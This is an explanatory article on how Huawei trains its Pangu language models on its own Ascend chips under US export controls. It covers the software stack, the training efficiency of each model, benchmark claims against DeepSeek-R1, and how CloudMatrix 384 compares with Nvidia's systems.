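# Huawei's Pangu models, Ascend chips and US export controls

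## What are Pangu, Ascend and MindSpore, and why does Huawei train on its own chips?

Pangu is a family of large AI models from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips. Huawei trains the models on Ascend, its own line of AI processors. MindSpore is Huawei's framework for writing and training neural networks, and many descriptions name it as the software that Pangu runs on. That was true of the early models and is doubtful for the later ones. The first large Pangu language model dates from 2021. The newest generation, openPangu-2.0, came out in stages between June and September 2026. (openPangu is Huawei's brand for Pangu models whose weights anyone may download under its licence.)

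A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training is shorter and shapes how the model answers and reasons. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu Team pre-trained a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens. The team fine-tuned the model on curated instructions and answers, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

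Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces part of each layer with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The larger openPangu-2.0 model has 505 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token, according to *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026), a launch report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The MoE design reduces the arithmetic needed for each token, but all 505 billion parameters must still be held in memory.

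### The controls, 2019 to 2024

Huawei announced its first large training chip, the Ascend 910, in October 2018 and launched it in August 2019. The Ascend programme predates the sanctions, which removed Huawei's alternatives to it over about five years.

The US took its first step in May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List, citing alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran. Nobody may send a listed company anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without a licence. The EAR covered American goods, and foreign goods whose controlled American content exceeded a set share, usually 25 per cent. This left a large gap, because TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that made the Ascend 910, could stay under the threshold and keep supplying Huawei from Taiwan.

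BIS closed the gap in 2020 by rewriting its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. From 15 May 2020 the rule covered chips Huawei designed if a foreign factory used such equipment to make them, as practically every advanced chip factory does. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that date and ended its shipments on 14 September, when a 120-day grace period ran out. In August BIS also extended the rule to chips that other companies designed, if Huawei was a party to the sale. These changes left Huawei unable to have its own advanced chips made at TSMC or to buy Nvidia's freely. In December 2020 BIS also listed SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker and the obvious replacement for TSMC.

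On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its chip controls from individual companies to all of China. An AI chip was controlled if it met two thresholds. Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both, since it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, the same processor with links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and added one for performance relative to chip area, which brought the A800 under the controls. In December 2024 it restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and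 feeds it data.

Huawei had already lost access to Nvidia in 2020, so the 2022 chip limits changed its market more than its own purchasing. Other Chinese companies could no longer buy the best Nvidia processors, which gave them a reason to consider Ascend. The same rules also made Ascend chips harder to produce by restricting equipment and American expertise for advanced Chinese factories. In May 2025, BIS went further and warned about using Ascend chips.

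Huawei trains on Ascend because it has little choice, but also because it sells Ascend. In September 2026 its rotating chairman Wang Tao described computing power as the core of the company's AI strategy and hardware as the way it earns money, as 李 reported in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (2026). Wang gave Pangu the narrower job of making Huawei's own products more intelligent. Yu Chengdong, who launched openPangu-2.0, said its size was modest because much of Huawei's computing power goes to other Chinese companies and the amount it keeps is very limited, according to IT之家. Huawei also presents openPangu as a best-practice reference for using Ascend, in a statement that the business daily 每日经济新闻 carried in *华为：openPangu-2.0预训练、SFT代码和后训练RL代码正式开源* (2026). So Pangu is partly a demonstration for customers, and Huawei has a commercial interest in the performance figures it publishes.

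### From chip to model

The lowest layer is the Ascend chip, which Huawei calls an NPU (neural processing unit) and which does the work that a graphics processor (GPU) does in an Nvidia system. *AcOrch* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ascend 910B as a set of cores, each with one "cube" unit and two "vector" units. The cube unit multiplies matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and it provides most of the chip's speed. The vector units handle lists of numbers, for example to add two lists or rescale one. Ascend cores are larger than GPU cores, so dividing work unevenly between them slows the chip more than it would a GPU.

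This design affects the models that run on the chips. A cube unit takes in two 16-by-16 matrices at a time. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) therefore recommends matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256, so that a matrix still divides evenly into 16-by-16 blocks after software splits it across several chips. The model's width, 7,680, is 30 times 256.

Programmers rarely address the cube and vector units directly. CANN, Huawei's low-level software for Ascend, supplies ready-made routines, called kernels, for common operations, and loads and runs them on the chip. CUDA has the same role on Nvidia hardware. Where CANN has no suitable kernel, a programmer can write one in the Ascend C language. The technology outlet 智东西 reports in *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) that Huawei did so for several unusual parts of openPangu-2.0, fusing operations into single kernels to make them faster.

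The framework sits above CANN, and researchers use it to write the model. They describe a network as a series of operations on arrays of numbers. The framework works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and passes the operations down to CANN. MindSpore is Huawei's framework. PyTorch, which began at Meta and which most AI researchers use, runs on Ascend through a plug-in that lets it call the NPU directly. Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* is a version of that plug-in.

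Training a large model also requires software that divides the work among thousands of chips. Nvidia's open-source library for this, Megatron, is built on PyTorch. Huawei's MindSpeed is used to run such training on Ascend chips. The model itself, meaning its code and trained parameters, runs on top of these layers. Neither the chip nor CANN ties Pangu to one framework, so identifying the framework Huawei used for a particular model requires evidence about that model.

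### PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ

There is clear evidence that Huawei trained its first two large language models on its own chips. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained three models, with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters, using MindSpore and CANN on a cluster of 2,048 Ascend 910 chips. They rounded the largest to 200 billion parameters and called it the largest Chinese language model to date. They filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes of mostly Chinese training text. TSMC most likely made the cluster's chips, since it had stopped shipping to Huawei only about seven months before the paper appeared.

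Memory was a large part of the difficulty. Ren, Wang and colleagues later estimated in *PanGu-Σ* (2023) that a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes for its parameters, gradients and optimizer states, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the largest PanGu-α needed 3.3 terabytes, about a hundred times the 32 gigabytes on one chip of that generation, not counting intermediate results.

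MindSpore's answer was a feature called Auto-parallel, which combined five techniques:

- data parallelism, in which copies of the model work on different text at the same time;
- operator-level parallelism, which splits a single matrix multiplication over several chips;
- pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers on different chips;
- optimizer parallelism, which shares out the training algorithm's records instead of duplicating them;
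- rematerialization, which discards intermediate results and computes them again when they are needed, trading time for memory.

Researchers could write the model almost as if it would run on one device and let MindSpore do much of the work of splitting it across many. In 2021 this was a good reason to use MindSpore, apart from Huawei's ownership of it.

PanGu-Σ followed in 2023, with 1.085 trillion parameters, and was trained on a quarter as many chips. Ren and colleagues estimated that a model of this size would ordinarily need more than 1,000 Ascend 910s. They had 512, with about 16 terabytes of combined memory, which was barely enough for the parameters and records alone. They got round this in two ways, both of which depend on the model being sparse, meaning that most of its parameters are unused at any moment.

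Most MoE models use a small trained component, the router, to choose the experts for each token, and it can overload some experts while others sit idle. PanGu-Σ instead uses the domain of the text (Chinese, English, program code and so on) to select a group of experts, then a fixed random table to assign each token in the vocabulary to one expert in that group. The table spreads the load, and chips that hold experts for different domains don't need to exchange tokens. Huawei could also extract the part of the model for one domain and deploy it alone.

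The second moved the training algorithm's records from the Ascend chips to the host processors' memory. Transferring all the parameters and corrections over the low-bandwidth connection between them at every step would be very slow. Since each step uses only some of the experts, the team transferred and updated only those. They report training at 69,905 tokens per second, 6.3 times the speed of a conventional MoE model with the same settings.

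The whole run covered 329 billion tokens in about 100 days. At the quoted speed it would have taken 54 days, so the average speed was little more than half that, possibly because of interruptions or slower phases. PanGu-Σ was trained on about 0.3 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 100 for Pangu Ultra two years later, and each expert was trained on only part of the total. Its parameter count is therefore a poor guide to its capability. In the team's own tests, the Chinese portion of PanGu-Σ still beat a 260-billion-parameter model from Baidu across 16 tasks, but the main achievement was fitting a very large model into a small cluster.

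### Does Pangu run on MindSpore?

The two 2025 reports describe different software from the earlier ones. A footnote in *Pangu Ultra* credits MindSpeed and Megatron with supporting the training, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* names the same pair. Megatron is a PyTorch library, so Huawei may have moved Pangu to PyTorch, but these mentions alone don't establish it.

The inference doesn't quite follow. Ascend's description of MindSpeed LLM, the part of MindSpeed for language models, includes separate installation guides for PyTorch and MindSpore. The toolkit depends on Megatron but can run on either framework, and neither Pangu report specifies which one Huawei used.

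Two further facts favour PyTorch. The public toolkit did not support pre-training DeepSeek-V3 with MindSpore until October 2025, about five months after the Pangu report, though Huawei may have had an internal version earlier. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese MoE model with a design close to that of Pangu Ultra MoE. And when Huawei published a 718-billion-parameter openPangu model, also called Ultra MoE, the installation guide from Ascend (2025) listed CANN, PyTorch and the PyTorch adapter but did not mention MindSpore. openPangu gives the same requirements for a smaller model, openPangu-R-7B-2512. These lists are for running a finished model, and a company can train in one framework and publish for another. PyTorch is still the more likely framework for the 2025 models, and nothing in their reports supports the common claim that they run on MindSpore.

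Huawei supports PyTorch because a company that wants to sell chips to other AI developers has to run the code they already have, and most of it is in PyTorch. One example is *Intern Lumina U2*, an image and language model from October 2026. According to *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), its developers added one import at the start of each program, which redirected calls meant for Nvidia's CUDA to the Ascend software, so they did not have to rewrite those calls. They did have to rebuild one component on Huawei's kernels, because it relied on a fast attention library that does not exist for Ascend. If Huawei had supported only MindSpore, they would have had to translate the whole model.

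Others have done the same with larger models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) continued the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Ascend, using both MindSpeed and an NPU-adapted version of TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library. US controls did not prevent this, since the EAR generally exempts published open-source software. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, in October 2023.

MindSpore remains the second option within MindSpeed, and it supports specialised tools such as MindSporeGL, which trains neural networks on graphs (networks of linked items such as users and products). Chen and colleagues treat MindSporeGL as the best existing system of its kind for Ascend, but found that in one test it used the chip's cube units only 7.41 per cent of the time, because it leaves data preparation to the host processor. They also found that their own system ran 2.31 times as fast on average.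 MindSpore also has some value to Huawei as insurance, because no foreign company or foundation directs its development.

It is only partly clear which framework Huawei used to train openPangu-2.0. On 28 September 2026 Huawei released the model's training code in two projects, openPangu-2.0-Training and openPangu-2.0-RL (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). The second handles reinforcement learning. 李 reports that it uses VERL, an open-source library patched to work with Ascend, to coordinate training the model, generating sample answers and scoring them. VERL's developers wrote it for PyTorch, so the reinforcement learning code belongs to the PyTorch ecosystem.

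The first project covers pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. 李 describes it as a unified framework with distributed training and custom kernels, which would fit PyTorch or MindSpore equally well. TechNode adds only that the project is for Ascend, so it is unclear which of the two frameworks Huawei used to pre-train openPangu-2.0.

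## How was Pangu trained on Ascend chips, and how well did the training work?

Huawei had to keep thousands of chips busy, whichever framework it used. The more chips share a model, the longer each one tends to wait for data from the others. Engineers track the effect with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic speed used for the model's own calculations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

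Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. So

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip)

At 50 per cent MFU, a training run takes twice as long as it would if the chips ran at peak speed throughout. Calculations that a chip repeats to save memory don't count towards MFU. MFU also doesn't measure the model's quality, so a model can train efficiently and still perform poorly.

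### Pangu Ultra

Huawei published the paper *Pangu Ultra* in April 2025. The model has 135 billion parameters and 94 layers, and Huawei trained it on 8,192 Ascend chips. Each server, or node, held eight chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each and a fast direct link between every pair. The links between nodes were slower, at 200 gigabits per second.

The team divided the model to suit this layout. Chips that split a matrix multiplication must communicate constantly, so the team put each group of eight in a single node. Eight nodes formed a pipeline in which each node held about 12 successive layers. Only the results at the boundaries between nodes passed over the slower network. One copy of the model therefore took up 64 chips, and the cluster held 128 copies.

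A pipeline wastes time at the start and end of every training step, because the last node has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first node later waits for the corrections to come back. Cutting the batch into smaller micro-batches reduces the waiting. With p pipeline stages and n micro-batches for each copy of the model, the idle share is

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

Here p is 8. For most of the run, each batch had 2,048 sequences, or 16 for each of the 128 copies. If a micro-batch was one sequence, n was 16 and the idle share was 7/23, or 30.4 per cent. Adding chips to run more copies raises the idle share, because each copy gets fewer sequences from the same batch.

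The team reduced the idle time by giving each node six short blocks of about two layers, taken from different depths of the model, instead of one block of 12. A micro-batch then passes through the nodes six times, but each stop is a sixth as long, so the later nodes start work sooner. This raises n in the formula to 96 and cuts the idle share to 7/103, or 6.8 per cent. The team reports idle shares of 30.45 per cent before the change and 6.8 per cent after it, so the inferred n of 16 is almost certainly right. The idle share was probably higher at first, at 12.7 per cent, because the batch for the first 1.2 trillion tokens was half as large.

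With this schedule and some load balancing between stages, MFU reached about 43 per cent. Further changes raised it to over 52 per cent. One broke large matrix multiplications into pieces so that the chips could send the first results while calculating the next. Another was a fused kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. The kernel reused a small template to keep unrelated documents apart, instead of building a full table for every sequence. The report calls the overall gain a 9 per cent relative improvement, but MFU rose by nine percentage points, which makes training about a fifth faster.

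Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it trained on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. MFU is relative to each chip's own peak, and a slower chip is easier to keep supplied with data, so Huawei's higher figure doesn't mean its cluster was faster.

Deep models are also prone to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error that can do lasting damage. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which can grow too large over 94 layers. The team therefore rescaled each layer's output before adding it, with a starting factor proportional to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. They compared this design with a conventional one in two otherwise identical 13-billion-parameter models. The conventional model had spikes and scored 0.42 on a set of English tests, against 0.45 for the new design. The full Pangu Ultra run had no spikes, which is good evidence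 that a long run on Ascend can be numerically stable.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

A month later Huawei described a much larger model, *Pangu Ultra MoE*, which has 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. The team trained it on about 6,000 chips.

The team chose the model's dimensions partly by simulation, because training many versions would cost too much. They first ran small trials with a 20-billion-parameter model, in which 256 experts per layer gave a clearly lower error than 64 or 128, while 512 lowered it little further. They then wrote a simulator of the Ascend 910B that estimated the time for each calculation, memory access and data transfer, and used it to compare about 10,000 designs. The simulator predicted that a training step of the final model would take 15.49 seconds; the actual time was 17.20 seconds.

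The winning design had 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 256 experts per layer, eight of which are chosen for each token, plus one expert that processes every token. According to the simulator, it would train nearly 15 per cent faster than the same design with 66 layers. Wide layers suit Ascend chips because they have high arithmetic speed relative to their memory and network bandwidth. The search predicted speed, not quality. The winning design is very close to DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of layers and experts and a width of 7,168. A design with exactly DeepSeek-V3's dimensions was among the simulator's eight best.

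MoE models generally have a lower MFU than dense ones. MFU counts only the arithmetic for the active parameters, but the cluster has to store and update all of them. Chips must also send tokens to the experts the router selects, some experts get more tokens than others, and each expert's matrices are small, so chips spend relatively more time on transfers and on starting new operations. An MoE model with a lower MFU can still process more tokens in the same time if it has fewer active parameters. On chips with the same peak speed, a model with 39 billion active parameters at 30 per cent MFU processes about twice as many tokens as one with 135 billion at 52 per cent.

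The Pangu team started with an MFU of 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips. One obstacle was communication between experts. Each layer's experts were spread across 32 chips in four nodes, and the usual method sends each token separately to its eight chosen experts, often over the slow network between nodes. The team split this exchange into two steps. Chips in matching positions in the four nodes first copied their tokens to one another, so that each node had every token it might need. Each node then distributed the relevant tokens over its fast internal links. By the team's count, this cut the traffic between nodes from eight units to three. The team also scheduled transfers to run during calculation, and reports that 95 per cent of the communication did.

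Memory was another constraint. Megatron's standard method saves memory by recomputing all of a layer's intermediate results. The Pangu team recomputed only those where doing so freed a lot of memory for little extra computation, and stored some others in the host processors' memory.

The third obstacle was uneven load, since a chip with popular experts delays all the others. Some MoE models limit how many tokens each expert can take and skip the rest. The team found that this harmed learning in the 20-billion-parameter model, and that the full-size model would skip even more tokens, about 8 per cent. They kept every token and moved the experts between chips, using recent training steps to predict which would be busy. They say this removes 80 to 90 per cent of the imbalance between chips in models with many small experts. It raised MFU by about a tenth.

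Huawei used a simpler solution in a smaller model from the same period. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, which the Pangu Team trained on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. Its 64 experts are divided into eight groups, typically one group per chip, and the router must pick one expert from each group. This gives every chip the same amount of work but limits the router's choice of experts.

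Pangu Ultra MoE's training reached a final MFU of 30.0 per cent on about 6,000 chips. The largest single gain came from reducing delays at the host processors, which had been sending instructions to the NPUs too slowly to keep them busy.

The reported speed of 1.46 million tokens per second agrees with the other details if the cluster had 6,144 chips and each sequence had 4,096 tokens. The published settings would then give 25.2 million tokens per step, at 17.20 seconds per step.

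The MFU is harder to reconcile with the chip's usual peak speed. At six operations per active parameter per token, 1.46 million tokens per second comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If that is 30 per cent of the peak, each chip has a peak of about 185 trillion operations per second, but the usual figure for the 910B is above 300 trillion. This estimate leaves out part of the attention arithmetic, but including it would close only some of the gap. Huawei may have counted a lower, sustained speed as the peak. With the usual figure, the MFU would be about 20 per cent, and Pangu Ultra's 52 per cent would also be lower if the team calculated it the same way. The improvement is real either way, since the number of tokens per chip rose by about 60 per cent, in line with the rise in MFU.

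*华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践* (赵, 2025) reported on 30 May Huawei's announcement that engineers had raised the MFU from 30 to 41 per cent in under a month, on a cluster of about 10,000 chips. The article also gives the size of the training data as more than 18 terabytes, which probably means 18 trillion tokens. Training on that much text would take about 143 days at the earlier speed.

### Scores against DeepSeek-R1

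Both reports put the finished models level with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

| Test | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.8 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
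| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |

Huawei chose the tests and ran its own models on them. The scores support parity with DeepSeek-R1 but not a lead, because AIME 2024 has 30 problems and both Pangu models were ahead by less than half a problem. Pangu Ultra also uses 135 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion for R1, so it needs about 3.6 times as much arithmetic to produce an answer of the same length. The comparison was soon out of date. Pangu Ultra MoE and the original R1 had both scored 70.0 on AIME 2025, but DeepSeek released an update on 28 May 2025 that scored 87.5.

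The scores of the Pangu Ultra base model, before post-training, call for caution because it did much better than its rivals on one reading test and much worse on another, which is odd. On RACE-High, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, it scored 97.0, while Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 50 and 57. On DROP, which asks for facts and simple calculations from a passage, it scored 61.0, while the same rivals scored between 81 and 89.

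The scoring method is probably part of the explanation. The rivals' scores match the ones DeepSeek published in December 2024, and DeepSeek scored RACE by checking which answer a model assigned the highest probability. The Pangu team says it mostly compared a model's output with the correct answer, which can give much higher scores on multiple-choice questions. Exam-style material in the training data may also have helped, because the last phase of pre-training drew on Huawei's own question banks. Neither factor explains the low DROP score.

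In early July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It cited an unusually close match between statistical patterns in the two models' parameters. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model. If the allegation were true, Alibaba would have done part of the training on its own hardware, and Pangu Pro MoE would not show that Huawei could train such a model from scratch on Ascend. The allegation did not cover the two larger models.

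### The showcase and openPangu-2.0

Huawei used the 2025 models to advertise its chips. *Pangu Ultra* ends its summary by offering the model and the training system to commercial customers. 赵 wrote on the website of the state-run Global Times that the MoE models proved China could carry out the whole process under its own control, and called them a "定心丸" (a reassurance) for the country's AI industry. The article repeats Huawei's efficiency figures without outside assessment.

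On 15 October 2025 Huawei released the weights of an updated Pangu Ultra MoE. 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), a notice on Huawei's Ascend developer site, specified at least 32 chips to run it. Anyone with the hardware can test how well the model answers, but the weights alone aren't enough to confirm the MFU or the number of chips used to train it.

Huawei promoted the next generation, openPangu-2.0, more ambitiously. When Yu Chengdong, also known as Richard Yu, launched it on 12 June 2026, he promised to make Pangu the best large model in the world, as 李 reported. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026) was less enthusiastic four days later. Huawei released the smaller Flash model, with 92 billion parameters, on 30 June and the 505-billion-parameter Pro on 31 July. 凤凰网科技 declared in the headline of *余承东说到做到* (2026)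 that Yu had kept his word.

智东西 was less impressed, noting that the technical report includes no comparison with other companies' models and that Huawei admits a clear gap with the best of them on complex software engineering. In August, Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) added that no independent benchmark organisation had confirmed Huawei's performance claims.

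Accounts of the hardware differ. Open Source For You says Huawei did all the pre-training on 910B chips, while 智东西 describes software that schedules the work on CloudMatrix 384 systems, which contain the newer 910C. Huawei claims a 30 per cent gain in training efficiency, but 智东西 and 李 both report it without a baseline, so it cannot be compared with the earlier MFU figures.

The amount of arithmetic is easier to estimate, as six operations per active parameter per token:

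| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 718 billion | 39 billion | about 18 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | 72 billion | 16 billion | 13 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro (2026) | 505 billion | 18 billion | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

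Huawei's 2026 flagship, openPangu-2.0-Pro, thus took about a third as much pre-training computation as Pangu Ultra, the company's 2025 dense model, although it was trained on two and a half times as much text. The saving in chip time was smaller, because MoE models use chips less fully. If openPangu-2.0-Pro ran at 30 per cent MFU, it needed about 60 per cent as much chip capacity as Pangu Ultra.

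This fits Yu's explanation that Huawei keeps little computing power for itself, but does not prove it, since a company with plenty of chips might also choose a sparse model. DeepSeek-V3's developers had Nvidia hardware, and training the model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Yu's second reason was that computing is so expensive that Huawei concentrates on response time and throughput. The design is consistent with that, because a model with only 18 billion active parameters needs relatively little computing power to run.

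Huawei Cloud replaced the model within months. On 1 November 2026 it announced that it would stop selling both 2.0 models on 6 November and shut them down on 30 November. IT之家's *华为云openPangu两款模型11月6日停售* (2026) reported that Huawei Cloud recommended models from DeepSeek and GLM, another Chinese model family, as substitutes and gave no name or date for a new Pangu. Some reports concluded that Huawei Cloud was dropping Pangu altogether. 第一财经's *华为云即将于本月中旬更新上线盘古模型开源版本* (2026) called this a misreading and said that openPangu-2.1-Pro would arrive on 15 November, which it did.

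The new model runs more efficiently and is better at coding and at powering agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), according to 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026). Three of the listed uses are specific to Huawei: operating its HarmonyOS system, writing apps for it and generating kernels for Ascend chips. The launch notice does not give the parameter count, token count or number of chips used in training.

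## How do Ascend systems compare with Nvidia's, and how Chinese are they?

Huawei competes with Nvidia by building larger machines out of weaker chips. CloudMatrix 384, which it launched in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips to work as one computer, or "supernode". Nvidia's closest product at the time, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), by the director of a Huawei software laboratory, gives peak figures for both systems. The per-chip figures below are those totals divided by the number of chips. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

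| | Nvidia NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic (petaFLOPS) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Arithmetic per chip | 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.40 |

With 16-bit numbers, one Nvidia chip does about as much arithmetic as 3.2 Ascends (2.5 ÷ 0.78), but Huawei's system does more in total because it has more than five times as many chips. Blackwell chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which the 910C cannot, so the gap per chip is wider for tasks that tolerate low precision.

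The 910C makes up for weaker silicon by using more of it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a package with two identical dies (pieces of silicon) that share eight stacks of memory. Each die has 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores.

### Optical links and their cost

Copper cables carry data fast only over short distances, which is why Nvidia keeps its 72 chips in one rack. According to the research group Epoch AI, each of those chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, but only 100 to chips in other racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical fibre to connect 16 racks, 12 for processors and four for switches. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to any of the other 383. Nvidia's links are therefore more than twice as fast in groups of up to 72 chips, but Huawei's are four times as fast in larger groups of up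 to 384.

CloudMatrix 384's faster links help mixture-of-experts models in particular. On 910B clusters, Pangu's engineers had to reorganise the traffic between experts to send less data over the slow links between servers. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that when a DeepSeek model was trained on CloudMatrix 384, sending tokens to experts and back took only 7.6 per cent of the chips' working time. Other communication still took about 45 per cent before optimisation, so the faster links removed one bottleneck but left others.

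Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's NVL72. Since it does 1.7 times as much arithmetic, each operation takes about 2.5 times as much energy. They also counted 6,912 optical transceivers in the system, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. They argue that China can accept the higher power use because it is short of advanced silicon but not of electricity.

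Nvidia designed a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 and dropped it. Patel and colleagues blame its cost, power consumption and unreliability. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's links between racks were too slow for a system of that size, according to *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026). Either way, a company with stronger chips has less need to connect hundreds of them.

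Huawei's paper on CloudMatrix 384 concerns inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with its experts spread over 320 dies, one to a die. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, with less than 50 milliseconds between successive tokens. That is comparable to the average of 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for each of its Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China and one generation older than Blackwell.

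Even that comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's performance, because DeepSeek's figure came from live service and Huawei's from a benchmark. Tan conceded that a trial deployment of a similar Huawei system reached only about half its benchmarked speed, partly because heavily used experts overloaded some chips. If the 910C in the CloudMatrix paper slowed by the same proportion, it would run at about half the speed of an H800.

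Most of the known Pangu training did not use CloudMatrix 384. The Pangu Ultra team described training on ordinary eight-chip servers, and the Pangu Ultra MoE team designed its model around a simulated 910B. When Huawei announced further work on Pangu Ultra MoE at the end of May 2025, it described using CloudMatrix 384 for reinforcement learning, not for pre-training. Accounts conflict on whether openPangu-2.0 was trained on CloudMatrix 384.

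### Software and reliability

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and failed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This is the most damaging episode for Huawei's case, because DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at getting performance out of hardware. The accounts don't explain what went wrong, so it is hard to tell whether Huawei has since fixed it.

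Much more detail is available about inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One graded the answers of twenty other models, on tens of thousands of prompts each. The other, which had an added vision component, answered questions about images. Yu served both with vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and its Ascend plug-in.

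Getting the two versions to work took twelve changes to the plug-in's source code. One fault corrupted the output without causing a crash. When Yu split the vision model into two successive halves on different chips, the plug-in merged streams of data that should have stayed separate. Under sustained load, the devices sometimes tried to read memory addresses that were out of range, which stopped the service. Yu wrote a monitor that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

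Speed was also disappointing. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests, and with six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. The chip is probably not the cause, because Tan reports that Huawei's own inference software handled 96 requests per chip at once.

Zuo and colleagues call moving existing programs to Ascend "almost friction-free", which is hard to reconcile with Yu's experience. Yu attributes the problems to Huawei having tested individual features but not many of their combinations. Customers running a common model in a standard configuration may therefore have little trouble, but those with a new design have to find the faults themselves. Yu tested only one machine and one version of the software, ran no parallel test on Nvidia hardware, and chose models that strain the least mature parts of the plug-in. Both models eventually ran correctly.

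Teams outside the Pangu group have also trained large models on Ascend. In June 2026, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that researchers from Huawei and three Shenzhen institutions had post-trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910C chips.

*SLAI T-Rex*, from one of those institutions, probably describes the same project. With the openly available training recipe, the system reached an MFU of only 11.67 per cent. The team raised this to 34.22 per cent by dividing the model differently, reducing the load on the host processors and rewriting kernels. One difficulty was DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only selected earlier tokens. It took about a quarter of the computing time, and the chips spent most of that time finding and moving data while their arithmetic units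 were largely idle.

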